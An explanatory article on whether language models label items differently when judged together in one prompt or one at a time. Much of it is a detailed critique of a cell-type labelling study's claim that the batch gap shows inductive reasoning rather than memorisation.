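# Joint and one-at-a-time judgement in language models, and what the difference says about memorisation and inference

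## Judging items together and judging them alone

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers now use these models to label items such as tweets, questionnaire statements and descriptions of cells. The model receives an item and a list of possible labels, and replies with the one that fits. Researchers can put many items into one prompt or give each its own, and cost is a strong reason to put them together. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculate that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 requests with one text and one variable per prompt, but 4,000 with 25 texts and all four variables per prompt. The two procedures do not always produce the same labels, and the differences are now used as evidence in a debate about whether a model only retrieves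 what it learned in training or can also infer a label from the material in the prompt.

A quiz with flags has the same structure. Suppose a page shows five unlabelled flags and the names of five countries: Brazil, Canada, Chad, Japan and Romania. Each name belongs to exactly one flag. Most people immediately recognise the flags of Brazil, Canada and Japan. The remaining two are almost identical vertical tricolours of blue, yellow and red, and anyone who remembers that Chad's blue is darker can tell them apart. Now suppose the same person sees only the Romanian flag, with the same five names to choose from. They still know that Chad's blue is darker, but they have no second flag to compare it with, so they have to guess between Chad and Romania.

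Each flag here is an item, the other four on the page are its companion items, and the five names are the candidate set. The one-to-one constraint is the rule that each name belongs to exactly one flag. In the joint condition, a single prompt contains all the items and asks for all the labels, while in the isolated condition each item has its own prompt. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, calls the joint condition "battery" and the isolated one "single-item". It also has a sequential mode, in which the questions arrive one at a time but the earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation.

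The candidate set stays the same in both conditions. Someone who can picture the flags of Brazil, Canada and Japan can still rule those names out when shown only one flag, so isolation does not entirely prevent elimination. It does remove the other flags from view and the need to keep answers consistent with one another, so a model can answer "Chad" twice across five separate prompts.

*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary one-at-a-time use as choosing, for each item x, the label y that maximises p(y | x). Joint inference chooses all the labels together to maximise p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ). A model that answers a joint prompt only approximates this, because it writes its labels in order. The third label can depend on all five flags and the first two labels, but the first label cannot depend on the third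 unless the model has written out some reasoning beforehand.

### Counting right answers

Item accuracy is the share of single items that receive the correct label. Fang, Jin and colleagues, whose 2025 cell study is discussed below, call it cell-level accuracy and average within each batch before averaging over batches. Whole-batch accuracy is the share of batches without a mistake. If a model labels eight of ten items correctly across two batches of five, item accuracy is 80 per cent. Whole-batch accuracy is 50 per cent if both mistakes fall in the same batch, and zero if each batch has one. A model that obeys the one-to-one constraint cannot make exactly one mistake in a batch, because four correct labels leave only the correct one for the fifth item. This gives the joint condition an advantage on whole-batch accuracy, so item accuracy is the fairer comparison. The joint-isolated gap is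 item accuracy in the joint condition minus item accuracy in the isolated condition, on the same items.

Even that number hides a good deal. Here are invented results for 200 items:

| | Right alone | Wrong alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right jointly | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Wrong jointly | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Accuracy is 60 per cent in both conditions, so the gap is zero, but 60 items, nearly a third, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The gap depends only on the difference between the two off-diagonal numbers, while consistency depends on their sum. Suppose instead that the model is right on 70 per cent of items jointly and 50 per cent alone. Judging the items together may have corrected 40 and made none wrong, or corrected 50 and made 10 wrong, and the two accuracies would be the same. The table can also understate the changes, because an item that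 is wrong in both conditions may get a different wrong label in each.

This happens with real models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies, which are cheaper to run, and described "flips", answers that change in both directions while overall accuracy stays about the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 such comparisons. In 145 of them the copy and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. That case is an outlier, since the median over the 145 was about 7 per cent of questions changed, counting both directions. Compressing a model is not the same as giving it companion items, but in both cases similar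 accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Pipal and colleagues' finding that six of eight models lose less than two percentage points between one tweet per prompt and a hundred therefore fixes the totals at the edge of such a table, but not the four numbers inside it.

Items can also land in the "right only jointly" cell by luck. A model that picks at random among five labels in both conditions will, on average, be right only jointly on 16 per cent of items (one chance in five of being right jointly, times four in five of being wrong alone) and right only alone on another 16 per cent. So with enough items one can nearly always find some that a model labels correctly only when it judges them jointly. Evidence that joint judgement helps comes from an excess of these items over the opposite kind. McNemar's test, the usual tool for this, sets aside the items on which nothing changed and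 checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A split of 50 to 10 is far beyond chance, while 30 to 30 is no evidence that either condition is better. However, the test assumes that items are independent, and in a one-to-one batch they are not, because one misplaced label forces another.

### Two senses of "memorised"

In the narrow sense, a model has memorised something when it can recall a particular training example. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) calls this verbatim memorisation, and tests for it by giving the model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. In the wide sense, the model has kept the content but not the wording. The paper calls this factual memorisation, and counts it as present when a model can answer questions about a fact that appeared only inside documents in its training.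 The researchers trained models on documents about invented events, which no model could have seen before, and found that the conditions that produce verbatim memorisation may not be the ones that produce factual memorisation. Training on bare structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, while training on varied documents about the same events, such as news articles and blog posts, improved them more.

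The border between memorisation and inference is not sharp. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, start from a description of memorisation as mapping features of the input directly to an output rather than applying a method. On that view, a model can answer "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?" from memory if its training included a differently worded question about air pressure with the answer "barometer". Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can reproduce a string exactly without having stored it, as when it counts from 1 to 1000, and that an English speaker who learns a German paragraph by heart relies on rote more than a German speaker does. They applied three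 measures of memorisation to the same training runs. By one measure the model memorised the most frequent strings first, and by the other two it memorised them last.

For a cell, memorisation in the narrow sense would mean that the model had seen that exact profile of gene activity in training, with its label. The wide sense includes textbook knowledge, such as the fact that the genes CD14 and LYZ mark monocytes and macrophages, two kinds of immune cell. Both count as stored associations, which are links between an item's features and a label that training left in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model with no stored associations in the wide sense could not label cells, just as nobody could do the flag quiz without having heard of Canada. Joint success can therefore be evidence, at most, against the idea that the model relied on memory alone.

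### Four things that pass for inference

Inference from the batch means using the other items in it, or the one-to-one constraint, to help reach a label. The term covers several quite different operations.

Deduction by elimination needs only the constraint and some labels already assigned. If Bhutan replaces Brazil on the list, someone who has never seen the Bhutanese dragon will match it to the one country left over, and would give a blank card the same label. Teachers have long known about this, and *Matching Test Items*, from the University of Illinois, advises them to list more responses than stimuli so that students cannot answer by elimination.

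Comparing items uses their own features. A model shown the two tricolours side by side can judge how dark each is against the other, which it can't do with one alone. The comparison also requires a stored association, but a relative one ("Chad's is darker"), which is useless without a second flag.

Unlabelled examples can also help to define a category. Suppose the task is to sort forty flags into "plain" and "busy", and nobody has defined either word. Someone who looks through all forty can see roughly where to divide them, which is impossible from a single flag. This is called transduction, a term Vladimir Vapnik brought into machine learning in the 1990s for reasoning directly from particular cases to other particular cases, without a general rule in between. In the version relevant here, the test items themselves inform the labels. Pipal and colleagues found that several models sorted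 tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches, and they suspect that the other tweets may have helped to locate the boundaries between topics.

Induction goes from particular cases to a general rule that can be applied without those cases in view. Someone who learns the flags of Denmark, Norway and Sweden may conclude that Nordic flags carry an off-centre cross, and can then place Finland's a week later without seeing the others again. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025), a paper on the mathematical theory of learning, describes supervised learning as usually pictured this way, with labelled training data as the particular cases. According to the same paper, induction and transduction are essentially equivalent when there is one test item and the learner may adopt a rule of any form, but they are not equivalent in general when there are several test items. A joint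 prompt need not contain any labelled cases. Without them, induction in the strict sense would require the model to treat its own early answers as labelled cases, extract a rule from them, and apply it to the rest. The model may do this, but a correct batch is weak evidence that it does. It would be much better evidence if the model wrote down a rule and then applied it in a fresh prompt to an item from outside the batch.

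### The argument

In some cases, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-o1*, found, a model labelled cells correctly within a batch and wrongly one at a time. They concluded that the model was "not merely retrieving memorized associations" but reasoning inductively. Without the biology, the argument runs:

1. With companion items in the prompt, the model gives an item the right label.
2. Without them, and with the same candidate set, the model gives that item a wrong label.
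3. If a stored association had been enough for the right label in the joint condition, it would have produced the right label in the isolated condition too.
4. So the joint success was not just the retrieval of a stored association.

Fang and colleagues do not state the third premise, but the conclusion depends on it, and it is the doubtful one. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model which fails a test of some competence must lack that competence. They list several ways this assumption goes wrong. The test may demand something extra. For example, models often do worse when a prompt asks which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The model may also have too little room to compute before it answers, or another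 process inside the network may interfere. The scoring method can also change the result. On one model and one set of school mathematics problems, Singh moved accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent by changing only the rule that extracts the answer from the model's text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neither a single success nor a single failure settles whether a model has a capacity, so the first premise needs the same caution.

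Fang and colleagues themselves write that context "activates latent knowledge". Taken literally, this means the knowledge was already in the weights and the accompanying items brought it out, which is retrieval. Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the model is doing something other than mere retrieval. That could be elimination, comparison or transduction, so concluding that it is induction requires a further step.

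Several other explanations fit the same pattern of answers. The model may have labelled the companion items from memory and given the remaining item the label left over. It may have compared the item with its companions and noticed a difference that the item alone does not show. The batch, though unlabelled, may have indicated the boundary between categories. The companions may have helped the model recall an association already in its weights. Or the answers may differ for reasons that have little to do with what the companions contain, such as the wording of the prompts, the answer format, how much reasoning the model writes, or how closely each prompt resembles the model's training data.

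## The cell-labelling experiment

Fang and colleagues base their argument on their own task, CellPuzzles, and on a smaller follow-up in which they gave models the same kind of cells one at a time. Nearly all the cells in a person's body carry the same genes, but a muscle cell and a lung cell use different ones. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, and a technique called single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies in each of thousands of cells. Some genes, called markers, indicate a cell's type. Others reveal very little about it because almost every cell needs them. For example, most genes whose names begin with RPL or RPS encode parts of the ribosome, which all cells use to build proteins.

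Biologists usually identify cells by sorting them into groups with similar gene activity, finding the genes specific to each group, and matching those genes with known markers (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). This method is slow and depends on expert knowledge, but it nearly always gives the experts other cells to compare with. Most automatic methods label each cell independently. Fang and colleagues wanted a test closer to what the experts do.

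### A puzzle

A CellPuzzles batch contains 8 to 15 cells from one donor, each of a different type. For each cell, the model gets a list of gene names ordered from most to least active, without numbers. It also gets some facts about the donor and a shuffled candidate set with one cell-type name per cell. It must assign each name to a different cell. The test has 1,095 batches, and the cells come from CELLxGENE, a large public collection of single-cell data.

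The example that Fang and colleagues publish with their code is shorter, with three cells from the lung of a 73-year-old woman who smokes and has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The names to match are "non-classical monocyte" (a kind of white blood cell), "epithelial cell of lung" (a cell of the lung's lining) and "smooth muscle cell". The list for cell 1 includes MYL9 and TPM2, two genes that muscle cells use to contract. The list for cell 3 begins with SCGB3A1 and SCGB1A1, which are typical of cells that line the airways. Cell 2 is harder to identify, because its list begins with MALAT1, FTL and TMSB4X, which are very active in many kinds of cell, and continues with a long run of ribosomal genes. A specialist might see a faint hint of a white blood cell, but few people would pick "non-classical monocyte" with any confidence from a dozen gene names. This hardly matters in the puzzle,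 because the other two names are easy to place and only "non-classical monocyte" is left for cell 2.

The instructions in this example encourage such an approach by telling the model to consider all the cells and names together, "rather than annotating each cell individually", and to write out its reasoning before the answer.

### How Cell-o1 learned to solve them

Fang and colleagues trained Cell-o1, a small model with 7 billion weights, for the task. It first learned to imitate 3,912 pieces of written reasoning by o1, a much larger OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same batch and the training makes those that score above the average of these answers more likely.

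The model earns the reward only when it labels every cell in a batch correctly. Ten right labels out of twelve earn no more than none, and when every attempt at a batch contains a mistake, the model learns nothing about which attempt was closest. Yu and colleagues later compared this reward with one that gives partial credit for each correct cell, using an open model called Qwen3-8B. With the all-or-nothing reward, item accuracy was 70.2 per cent and whole-batch accuracy was 28.2 per cent. With partial credit, they were 71.9 and 31.1 per cent. The strict reward therefore probably lowered Cell-o1's accuracy a little. More importantly for the question of joint and isolated judgement, it pushes the model towards assignments that are right as a whole, and Cell-o1 never practised on single cells.

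On the full test, Cell-o1 labelled 68.5 per cent of cells correctly and got 32.9 per cent of batches entirely right. The best model without special training was o1, with 64.8 and 19.0 per cent respectively. Fang and colleagues write that Cell-o1 beats o1 by over 73 per cent, which is the relative difference between the two whole-batch figures.

Fang and colleagues also trained a version of Llama, an open model from Meta, with 8 billion weights, to give the labels directly and write no reasoning. On the same test, it labelled 64.1 per cent of cells correctly, almost the same as o1, but it got every cell right in 29.7 per cent of batches, more than one and a half times o1's share. Its mistakes must therefore have been concentrated in fewer batches. A plausible explanation is that training on batches taught it to produce consistent assignments without written reasoning.

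### The same cells alone

For the isolated condition, which they describe in an appendix, Fang and colleagues put each of 991 cells from 89 batches (about 11 per batch) in its own prompt. They kept the facts about the donor and the whole candidate set, but removed the other cells and the instruction to use each name exactly once. Random guessing would get about one cell in eleven right in both conditions, so the table below does not favour the joint condition in that respect.

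| Model | Alone (%) | Jointly (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47.0 | 73.3 | +26.3 |
| o3-mini | 48.3 | 67.8 | +19.5 |
| Cell-o1 | 50.2 | 69.5 | +19.3 |
| Qwen, trained to answer directly | 38.9 | 56.3 | +17.4 |
| Llama, trained to answer directly | 47.1 | 64.4 | +17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 43.2 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 | 23.3 | −4.3 |

Five of the seven models do much better when given the whole batch at once. Fang and colleagues conclude both that the models do more than retrieve and that they reason inductively.

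The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is the best evidence for the first half of that conclusion. Their scores differ by only six points when they see each cell alone, but by thirty when they see the whole batch. If labelling a batch were just labelling eleven cells in a row from memory, two models with similar scores on single cells should also have similar scores on batches. Evidently o1 does something with the batch that GPT-4o does not, or does much less well. That could be elimination, comparing the cells, or recalling facts about one cell when prompted by another. The table cannot separate these possibilities, partly because a model that sees one cell has neither other cells to compare it with nor any reason to think that the other names on the list belong to other cells.

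The results give much less support to the second half of the conclusion, that this is inductive reasoning. If the gap came from the kind of reasoning that a model writes out, models that write none should show a smaller gap. But the Llama and Qwen models answer directly, and their gaps of about 17 points are close to Cell-o1's 19. GPT-4o gains almost nothing, although the published prompt asks for detailed reasoning. A large gap is therefore not evidence of written reasoning. Llama and Qwen may still carry out some inference inside the network before they write their first word, so their direct answers don't prove that they only retrieve.

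### Unfamiliar prompts and invalid answers

A simpler explanation for three of the five large gaps is that Fang and colleagues trained Cell-o1 and the direct-answer versions of Llama and Qwen on batches, so a prompt with a single cell is unlike anything in that training. The unfamiliar format could lower these models' scores even if they know just as much about the cells. The size of this effect is unknown, but in the isolated condition the share of the two direct-answer models' answers in the required format fell to about 60 per cent, a clear sign that the change of format disturbed them.

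How much this matters depends on whether an invalid answer counts as wrong, which Fang and colleagues do not say. If it does, and about 40 per cent of the single-cell answers were invalid, then Llama's accuracy was about 78 per cent on valid single-cell answers and 70 per cent on joint ones, and Qwen's was 65 and 60 per cent. The gap would then reverse, with both models labelling single cells slightly better than cells in a batch, unless the invalid answers fell mostly on the hard cells.

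The 60 per cent may, however, be a share of batches rather than cells. Qwen's figure is 59.55 per cent, which is 53 out of 89, and no whole number of cells out of 991 rounds to it. If a batch passed only when all its single-cell answers were valid, the 36 batches that failed may have contained as few as 36 invalid answers. Leaving those out would raise Qwen's isolated accuracy from 38.9 to about 40 per cent, and the gap would barely narrow. The results for these two models are therefore compatible with either a large gain from the batch or a small loss, and determining which would require the individual answers.

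None of this applies in the same way to o1 and o3-mini, which were not trained on CellPuzzles, so their results are cleaner evidence than Cell-o1's. Cell-o1's results are also not fully independent of o1's, because Cell-o1 learned how to work through a batch by imitating o1.

### How much o1 wrote

o1's answers averaged about 152 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a cell on its own and about 75 per cell in a batch, so longer output about each cell does not explain why it did better in a batch.

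This does not fully settle the matter, because a batch of eleven cells at 75 tokens each comes to over 800 tokens, and a label near the end can draw on everything before it, including what the model wrote about other cells. A cell labelled alone has only its own 152 tokens. The count also probably covers only the visible answer. OpenAI hides most of o1's reasoning from users, and o1 may well use more of it on eleven cells than on one. A fair test would give o1 a fixed amount of reasoning in both conditions.

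### Were these 89 batches typical?

The joint scores of o1 and o3-mini on the 89 batches are surprisingly high. On these batches o1 got 73.3 per cent of cells right, compared with 64.8 per cent on all 1,095. Yu and colleagues list o3-mini at 58.0 per cent on the full test, ten points below its score here. The other models did not make similar gains, which suggests that the 89 batches are not just easier than the rest. Cell-o1 rose from 68.5 to 69.5 per cent, the direct-answer Llama from 64.1 to 64.4, and GPT-4o from 42.5 to 43.2, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 25.8 to 23.3.

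These batches may have happened to suit OpenAI's reasoning models, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some setting. If o1's usual joint accuracy is closer to 65 per cent, its gap would be about 18 points instead of 26, and o3-mini's would be about 10 instead of 19. This calculation is rough because it compares isolated scores on one group of cells with joint scores on a larger group, and batches that suit a model jointly may also suit it alone. Still, it suggests that the two gaps that are otherwise the most convincing may be smaller than measured, though it gives little reason to doubt that they exist.

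### "In some cases"

Fang and colleagues write "in some cases" without saying how many cells a model got right only in the batch, or how many it got right only alone. The totals put rough limits on both numbers. Of 991 cells, o1 got about 466 right alone and 726 right jointly, a net gain of 260, so it got at least 260 right only in the batch. That number could be as high as 525 if o1 corrected every cell it had got wrong alone and got wrong in the batch 265 that it had got right alone. Even that split is much too uneven to be chance. Joint presentation therefore almost certainly helped o1 overall, but the totals don't show how often it also did harm.

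The phrase means much less for the models at the bottom of the table. GPT-4o-mini labelled about 274 cells correctly one at a time and 231 jointly, but as many as 231 cells could have been right only in the batch. Examples like those Fang and colleagues describe may therefore be easy to find even in a model that did worse in the batch. GPT-4o gained only about 23 cells, which may be noise.

Whole-batch accuracy adds little here. With 89 batches, a score of 1.1 per cent means that the model got one batch entirely right. A model with 47 per cent item accuracy would get a batch of eleven entirely right about once in 4,000 attempts if its mistakes on separate cells were independent. Near-zero whole-batch scores in the isolated condition are therefore expected from the item accuracies and are no further evidence about reasoning.

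### Taking away the names instead

Fang and colleagues also ran the puzzles with the cells together but without the candidate set, so the model had to come up with the names itself. In this open-ended version, o1 scored 44.1 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent in the ordinary version.

If the model relies heavily on elimination in CellPuzzles, removing the list should cause a large drop, because the model can still compare the companion cells but can no longer cross names off. However, removing the list also makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to elimination. Most people find it easier to recognise the right answer among a dozen than to produce it, and the model must also find the right level of detail. The answer "neuron" may be true of a cell whose official label names a particular kind of neuron in a particular layer of the brain.

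The two figures also come from different scoring rules, so the difference of about 21 points does not cleanly measure how much the list helps. Scoring free answers always involves a choice of this kind. *MAT-Cell* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of cell labelling by language models, gives half marks for partly correct answers when there is no list but requires an exact match when there is one. It would be equally unwise to read anything into the closeness of 44.1 per cent (companions but no list) and 47.0 per cent (list but no companions). The most useful missing figure is the score for a single cell with neither list nor companions, which would show whether companions still help when there are no options to eliminate.

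### Elimination at work, and going wrong

The models' own reasoning gives more direct evidence. Fang and colleagues print the reasoning for one batch of ten cells, and it plainly includes elimination, with some cells given names that the others have left free. One batch can't show how often models do this, and the reasoning a model writes is not always how it reached its answer. But the fact that the example relies so much on elimination is some evidence against the claim about induction.

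The same habit leads to an error that Fang and colleagues call "forced assignment". The rule requires every name to go to some cell, so when no better name is left, a model may give a cell one that its genes hardly support. That does no harm if the earlier labels are right, but if one is wrong, it leads to more wrong labels.

Yu and colleagues describe a case of this with kidney cells. The kidney filters blood through long tubes, and the cells in successive stretches of a tube are closely related. Activity in the gene SLC12A3 indicates the distal convoluted tubule, UMOD and SLC12A1 the thick ascending limb, and ALDOB, FABP1 and MIOX the proximal tubule. Cell-o1 misread these markers in one batch. It could use each name only once, so each wrong label took a name that belonged to another cell, and the mistakes spread. In the isolated condition, a wrong answer about one of these cells would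 not have affected the answers about the others.

So the constraint can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how good the first labels are. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the seven models on single cells, is the only one that does worse in a batch. It gets barely a quarter of single cells right, so it has few reliable labels to use in ruling out others. But the quality of the first labels cannot fully explain the differences between models, because GPT-4o scores only six points below o1 on single cells and still gains very little from batching.

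### What the other cells reveal about a gene list

A batch has uses besides elimination. CellPuzzles lists genes in order of activity, but the most active genes are often the least informative. To measure how much this matters, Yang and colleagues built new batches of 7 to 15 cells from humans, mice and monkeys, gave the models a fixed candidate set, and varied the genes in the prompt. One version listed the 25 most active genes, and another listed genes whose activity differs between cells.

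GPT-4.1, asked to reason step by step, labelled 17.6 per cent of the human cells correctly when given the most active genes and 74.5 per cent when given the genes that differ. Its accuracy rose from 33.2 to 68.1 per cent on mouse cells and from 52.0 to 86.8 per cent on monkey cells. Giving it both lists for the human cells produced 67.2 per cent, less than the genes that differ produced alone, so the most active genes seem to lower the model's accuracy as well as waste space.

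Finding which genes differ between cells requires looking at more than one cell. In Yang and colleagues' better version, the researchers made this comparison before the model saw anything. A CellPuzzles prompt leaves it to the model, which can use the fact that MALAT1 is near the top of most of the dozen lists while UMOD is near the top of only one. With a single list, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about which genes are common everywhere. Comparing lists could therefore account for part of the joint-isolated gap, and this would be inference from the batch, though again not induction.

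The support for this is indirect because Yang and colleagues did not test the same cells both alone and alongside other cells. Their scores are also not comparable with those on CellPuzzles. Cell-o1 reached only 24.3 per cent when labelling their human cells from the most active genes, against 68.5 per cent on the original test.

### Later results on CellPuzzles

The best scores on the original 1,095 batches now come from scOPD, a training method that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026. Like Cell-o1's training, it first teaches the model to imitate o1's reasoning. Then, when the model gets a batch wrong, it learns step by step from one of its own successful attempts at the same batch, if there is one. At test time the model makes eight attempts, finds the cells on which they disagree, and reconsiders only those. Starting with Llama 3.1 8B, the method achieves an item accuracy of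 73.8 per cent and a whole-batch accuracy of 37.4 per cent.

The improvement since 2025 is real but modest. Yu and colleagues list Cell-o1 as getting 69.8 per cent of cells and 27.8 per cent of whole batches right, while the original paper reports 68.5 and 32.9 per cent. The gain in whole batches is therefore ten points using Yu and colleagues' figure, or under five using the original. Some of the improvement also comes from the extra attempts. Without the final round of reconsideration, the version built on Qwen3-8B gets 69.8 per cent of cells right, the same as Cell-o1 in Yu and colleagues' table.

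The analysis of the eight attempts shows how tightly the labels in a batch depend on one another. When all the attempts of the Qwen3-8B version agreed, 89.9 per cent of its labels were right. When they disagreed most, 46.4 per cent of its labels were right, and only 5.2 per cent of batches were entirely right. Reconsidering the disputed cells in those difficult batches improved item accuracy but slightly reduced the number of perfect batches, because correcting one label can make the model change another that had been right.

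Yu and colleagues also include three specialised programs that label each cell independently: ChatCell, GenePT and Cell2Sentence. These get between 10.6 and 21.9 per cent of the CellPuzzles cells right, far below scOPD. The gap is not clear evidence that joint judgement helps, because the programs also differ from scOPD in size, design and training. Even when o1 sees one cell at a time, it scores more than twice as high as any of the three.

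Neither Yu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compare joint and isolated answers on the same cells. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the isolated condition on newer models, so the figures for the gap on this task are still based on 89 batches and seven models from 2024 and 2025.

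## How often joint and separate answers agree on other tasks

Gaps as large as those on the cells are unusual. In most other comparisons of the two conditions, item accuracy changes by only a few points, and falls more often than it rises. Most of these tasks have no one-to-one constraint. Every film review in a batch can be positive, so labelling nine reviews doesn't rule out any label for the tenth. Such tasks show how sharing a prompt affects answers when a model cannot use elimination.

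### Batches of similar items

Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025), in *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, gave seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, six kinds of classification problem, such as deciding whether a film review was positive or whether a sentence was grammatical. Their accuracy averaged 75.5 per cent with one problem per prompt and 72.3 per cent with batches of 3 to 100. GPT-4 always kept at least 90 per cent of its single-problem accuracy when problems were batched. Across all seven models, this was true in about three quarters of cases.

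But on one of the six tasks, almost every model did better in batches, as Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) note in *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, a longer follow-up. The task is SNLI, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They do not explain the improvement. The line between contradicting and doing neither is unclear, and seeing other pairs may help a model to place it. Seeing other examples may also be why several models sorted tweets by topic better in the larger batches that Pipal and colleagues tested. However, only 611 of those tweets had topic labels, so the topic scores for the largest batches come from one or two prompts each. On the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet was relevant, most models lost 5 to 9 points in batches of 1,000.

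The follow-up also compares the kinds of mistake models make in the two conditions. The mix of wrong labels differed significantly in only 9 of 180 combinations of model, task and batch size, which is what chance alone would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold. So batching did not change the kinds of error models made. It may still have changed which items they got wrong, since the same mix of wrong labels can fall on different items.

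A model has to learn to answer several questions at once. FLAN-T5-XL, an older model with 3 billion weights, judged the grammar of single sentences with 80.2 per cent accuracy, but when Wang and colleagues gave it five sentences together, it answered for only one. Before instruction tuning (the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests), Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 60.6 per cent when it answered in batches of five. After tuning, it fell only from 80.5 to 79.4 per cent. A negative gap can therefore come from an unfamiliar format. The direct-answer models in the cell study may have had the reverse problem, with single cells being the unfamiliar case.

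### Different questions in one prompt

Small changes to the task can turn a small loss of accuracy into a large one. Wang and colleagues used the same batches but asked which numbered texts belonged under each label, instead of asking for a label for each text. Someone who can label ten reviews can also list the positive ones, so the two tasks need the same knowledge. But accuracy was 12.1 points lower than in ordinary batches when one prompt asked for all the lists, and 32.0 points lower when each label had its own prompt.

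Part of this loss comes from keeping track of numbers while classifying. When the researchers replaced each text with its correct label, the three strongest models selected the right numbers almost perfectly, so selecting numbers is not difficult for them by itself. Showing the models an example of labelling the texts first and then making the lists raised accuracy by only 1.0 point with one prompt and 3.1 points with separate prompts.

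The difference between the two versions is more relevant to the cells. When each label had a separate prompt, models often put one text under two labels or under none. With all the labels in one prompt, they could see their earlier lists and contradicted themselves less, and accuracy was 19.9 points higher. This is a joint-isolated gap for labels instead of items, and it is about as large as the gaps on the cells. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A text counts as correct only if every list treats it correctly, so a model that makes each of four decisions with 90 per cent accuracy gets all four right for only about 66 per cent of texts if its mistakes are independent. A model that can see all its answers can avoid some of these mistakes when the answers constrain each other.

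Mixing different tasks in one prompt, on the other hand, usually lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B prompts with 2 to 10 reasoning problems. When all the problems came from the same test, such as one of school mathematics, the models did roughly as well as on single problems. When each came from a different test, accuracy was lower than on single problems in 81.7 per cent of 540 comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points. It was higher in the rest by an average of 2.9 points, so the average loss across all comparisons was between 10 and 11 points.

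Pipal and colleagues found a smaller loss of the same kind when they asked more questions about each tweet. Seven of their eight models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points when the number of questions rose from one to 25, and the eighth lost 15.5. To test whether the length of the prompt caused the loss, they wrote an equally long prompt with only four questions and filled the rest with background text about content moderation. The models were as accurate with this prompt as with the short four-question one, so the loss came from the number of different questions rather than the length.

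### More items or more text?

A large batch also makes a long prompt, so a loss of accuracy could come from the number of items or from the length of the prompt. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tried to separate the two. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eight simple tasks, such as telling odd numbers from even ones or identifying the language of a sentence. They removed every item that any model got wrong when it was presented alone. Then they put between 2 and 2,000 of the remaining items in a prompt and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews.

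Success fell slowly up to about 100 items, then sharply. At 2,000 items, every model was right less than 20 per cent of the time. To test the effect of length, the researchers added irrelevant sentences about green grass and blue sky to each item, raising the average length from 136 to 326 tokens. With the number of items unchanged, this made little difference. A model can probably ignore repeated filler more easily than real text, but a comparison of naturally long and short items gave a similar result. With the number of items fixed, the correlation between length and success was close to zero.

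The collapse may overstate how much worse the models label individual items. A model that labels each item with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and makes independent mistakes, will label 1,000 items without error only 37 per cent of the time. A wrong "positive" can cancel a wrong "negative" in the total, but the model can also add up correct labels wrongly. When Chen and colleagues asked some of the models to write out every label, Gemini 2.5 Flash mislabelled something in 13.4 per cent of runs, usually only a few items (5.5 on average). Grok 4 Fast did so in 22.4 per cent of runs, with an average of 117 wrong labels, so it must sometimes have lost track of its place for long stretches of the list.

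Models also left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, nearly all with 500 items or more. The model suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those runs.

The design can detect only harm from batching, because it keeps only items that every model labels correctly alone. This excludes the cases in which companion items could have corrected a mistake. In the invented table of 200 items near the start, the design would keep the 120 that were right alone and count the 30 of them that batching made wrong, but it would leave out the 30 that batching corrected. The results are good evidence about how models lose track of large batches, but they cannot show whether the overall gap is positive or negative. They are also weak evidence against batches of 8 to 15 cells, which are well below the size at which the collapse begins.

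### Less reasoning about each item

Models that reason before answering can also reason less about each question when questions are batched. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, gave o1 and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, 100 questions from each of 13 tests, either alone or in batches of 5, 10 or 15. Average reasoning per question fell from 2,950 tokens for single questions to 710 in batches of 15, but accuracy rose from 75.0 to 78.2 per cent.

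Some of that rise looks doubtful. On SciTab, a test of claims about tables in scientific papers, R1 jumped from 71 to 98 per cent in batches of five, while o1 stayed at 70. Better judgement is unlikely to explain such a jump in only one of two otherwise similar models, so there may have been an error in the run or the scoring. Without SciTab, R1's gain at batches of 15 shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.9. R1's scores on two other tests also look swapped, since it scored 42 per cent on Math500 and 80 on BBEH, while o1 scored 88 and 42.

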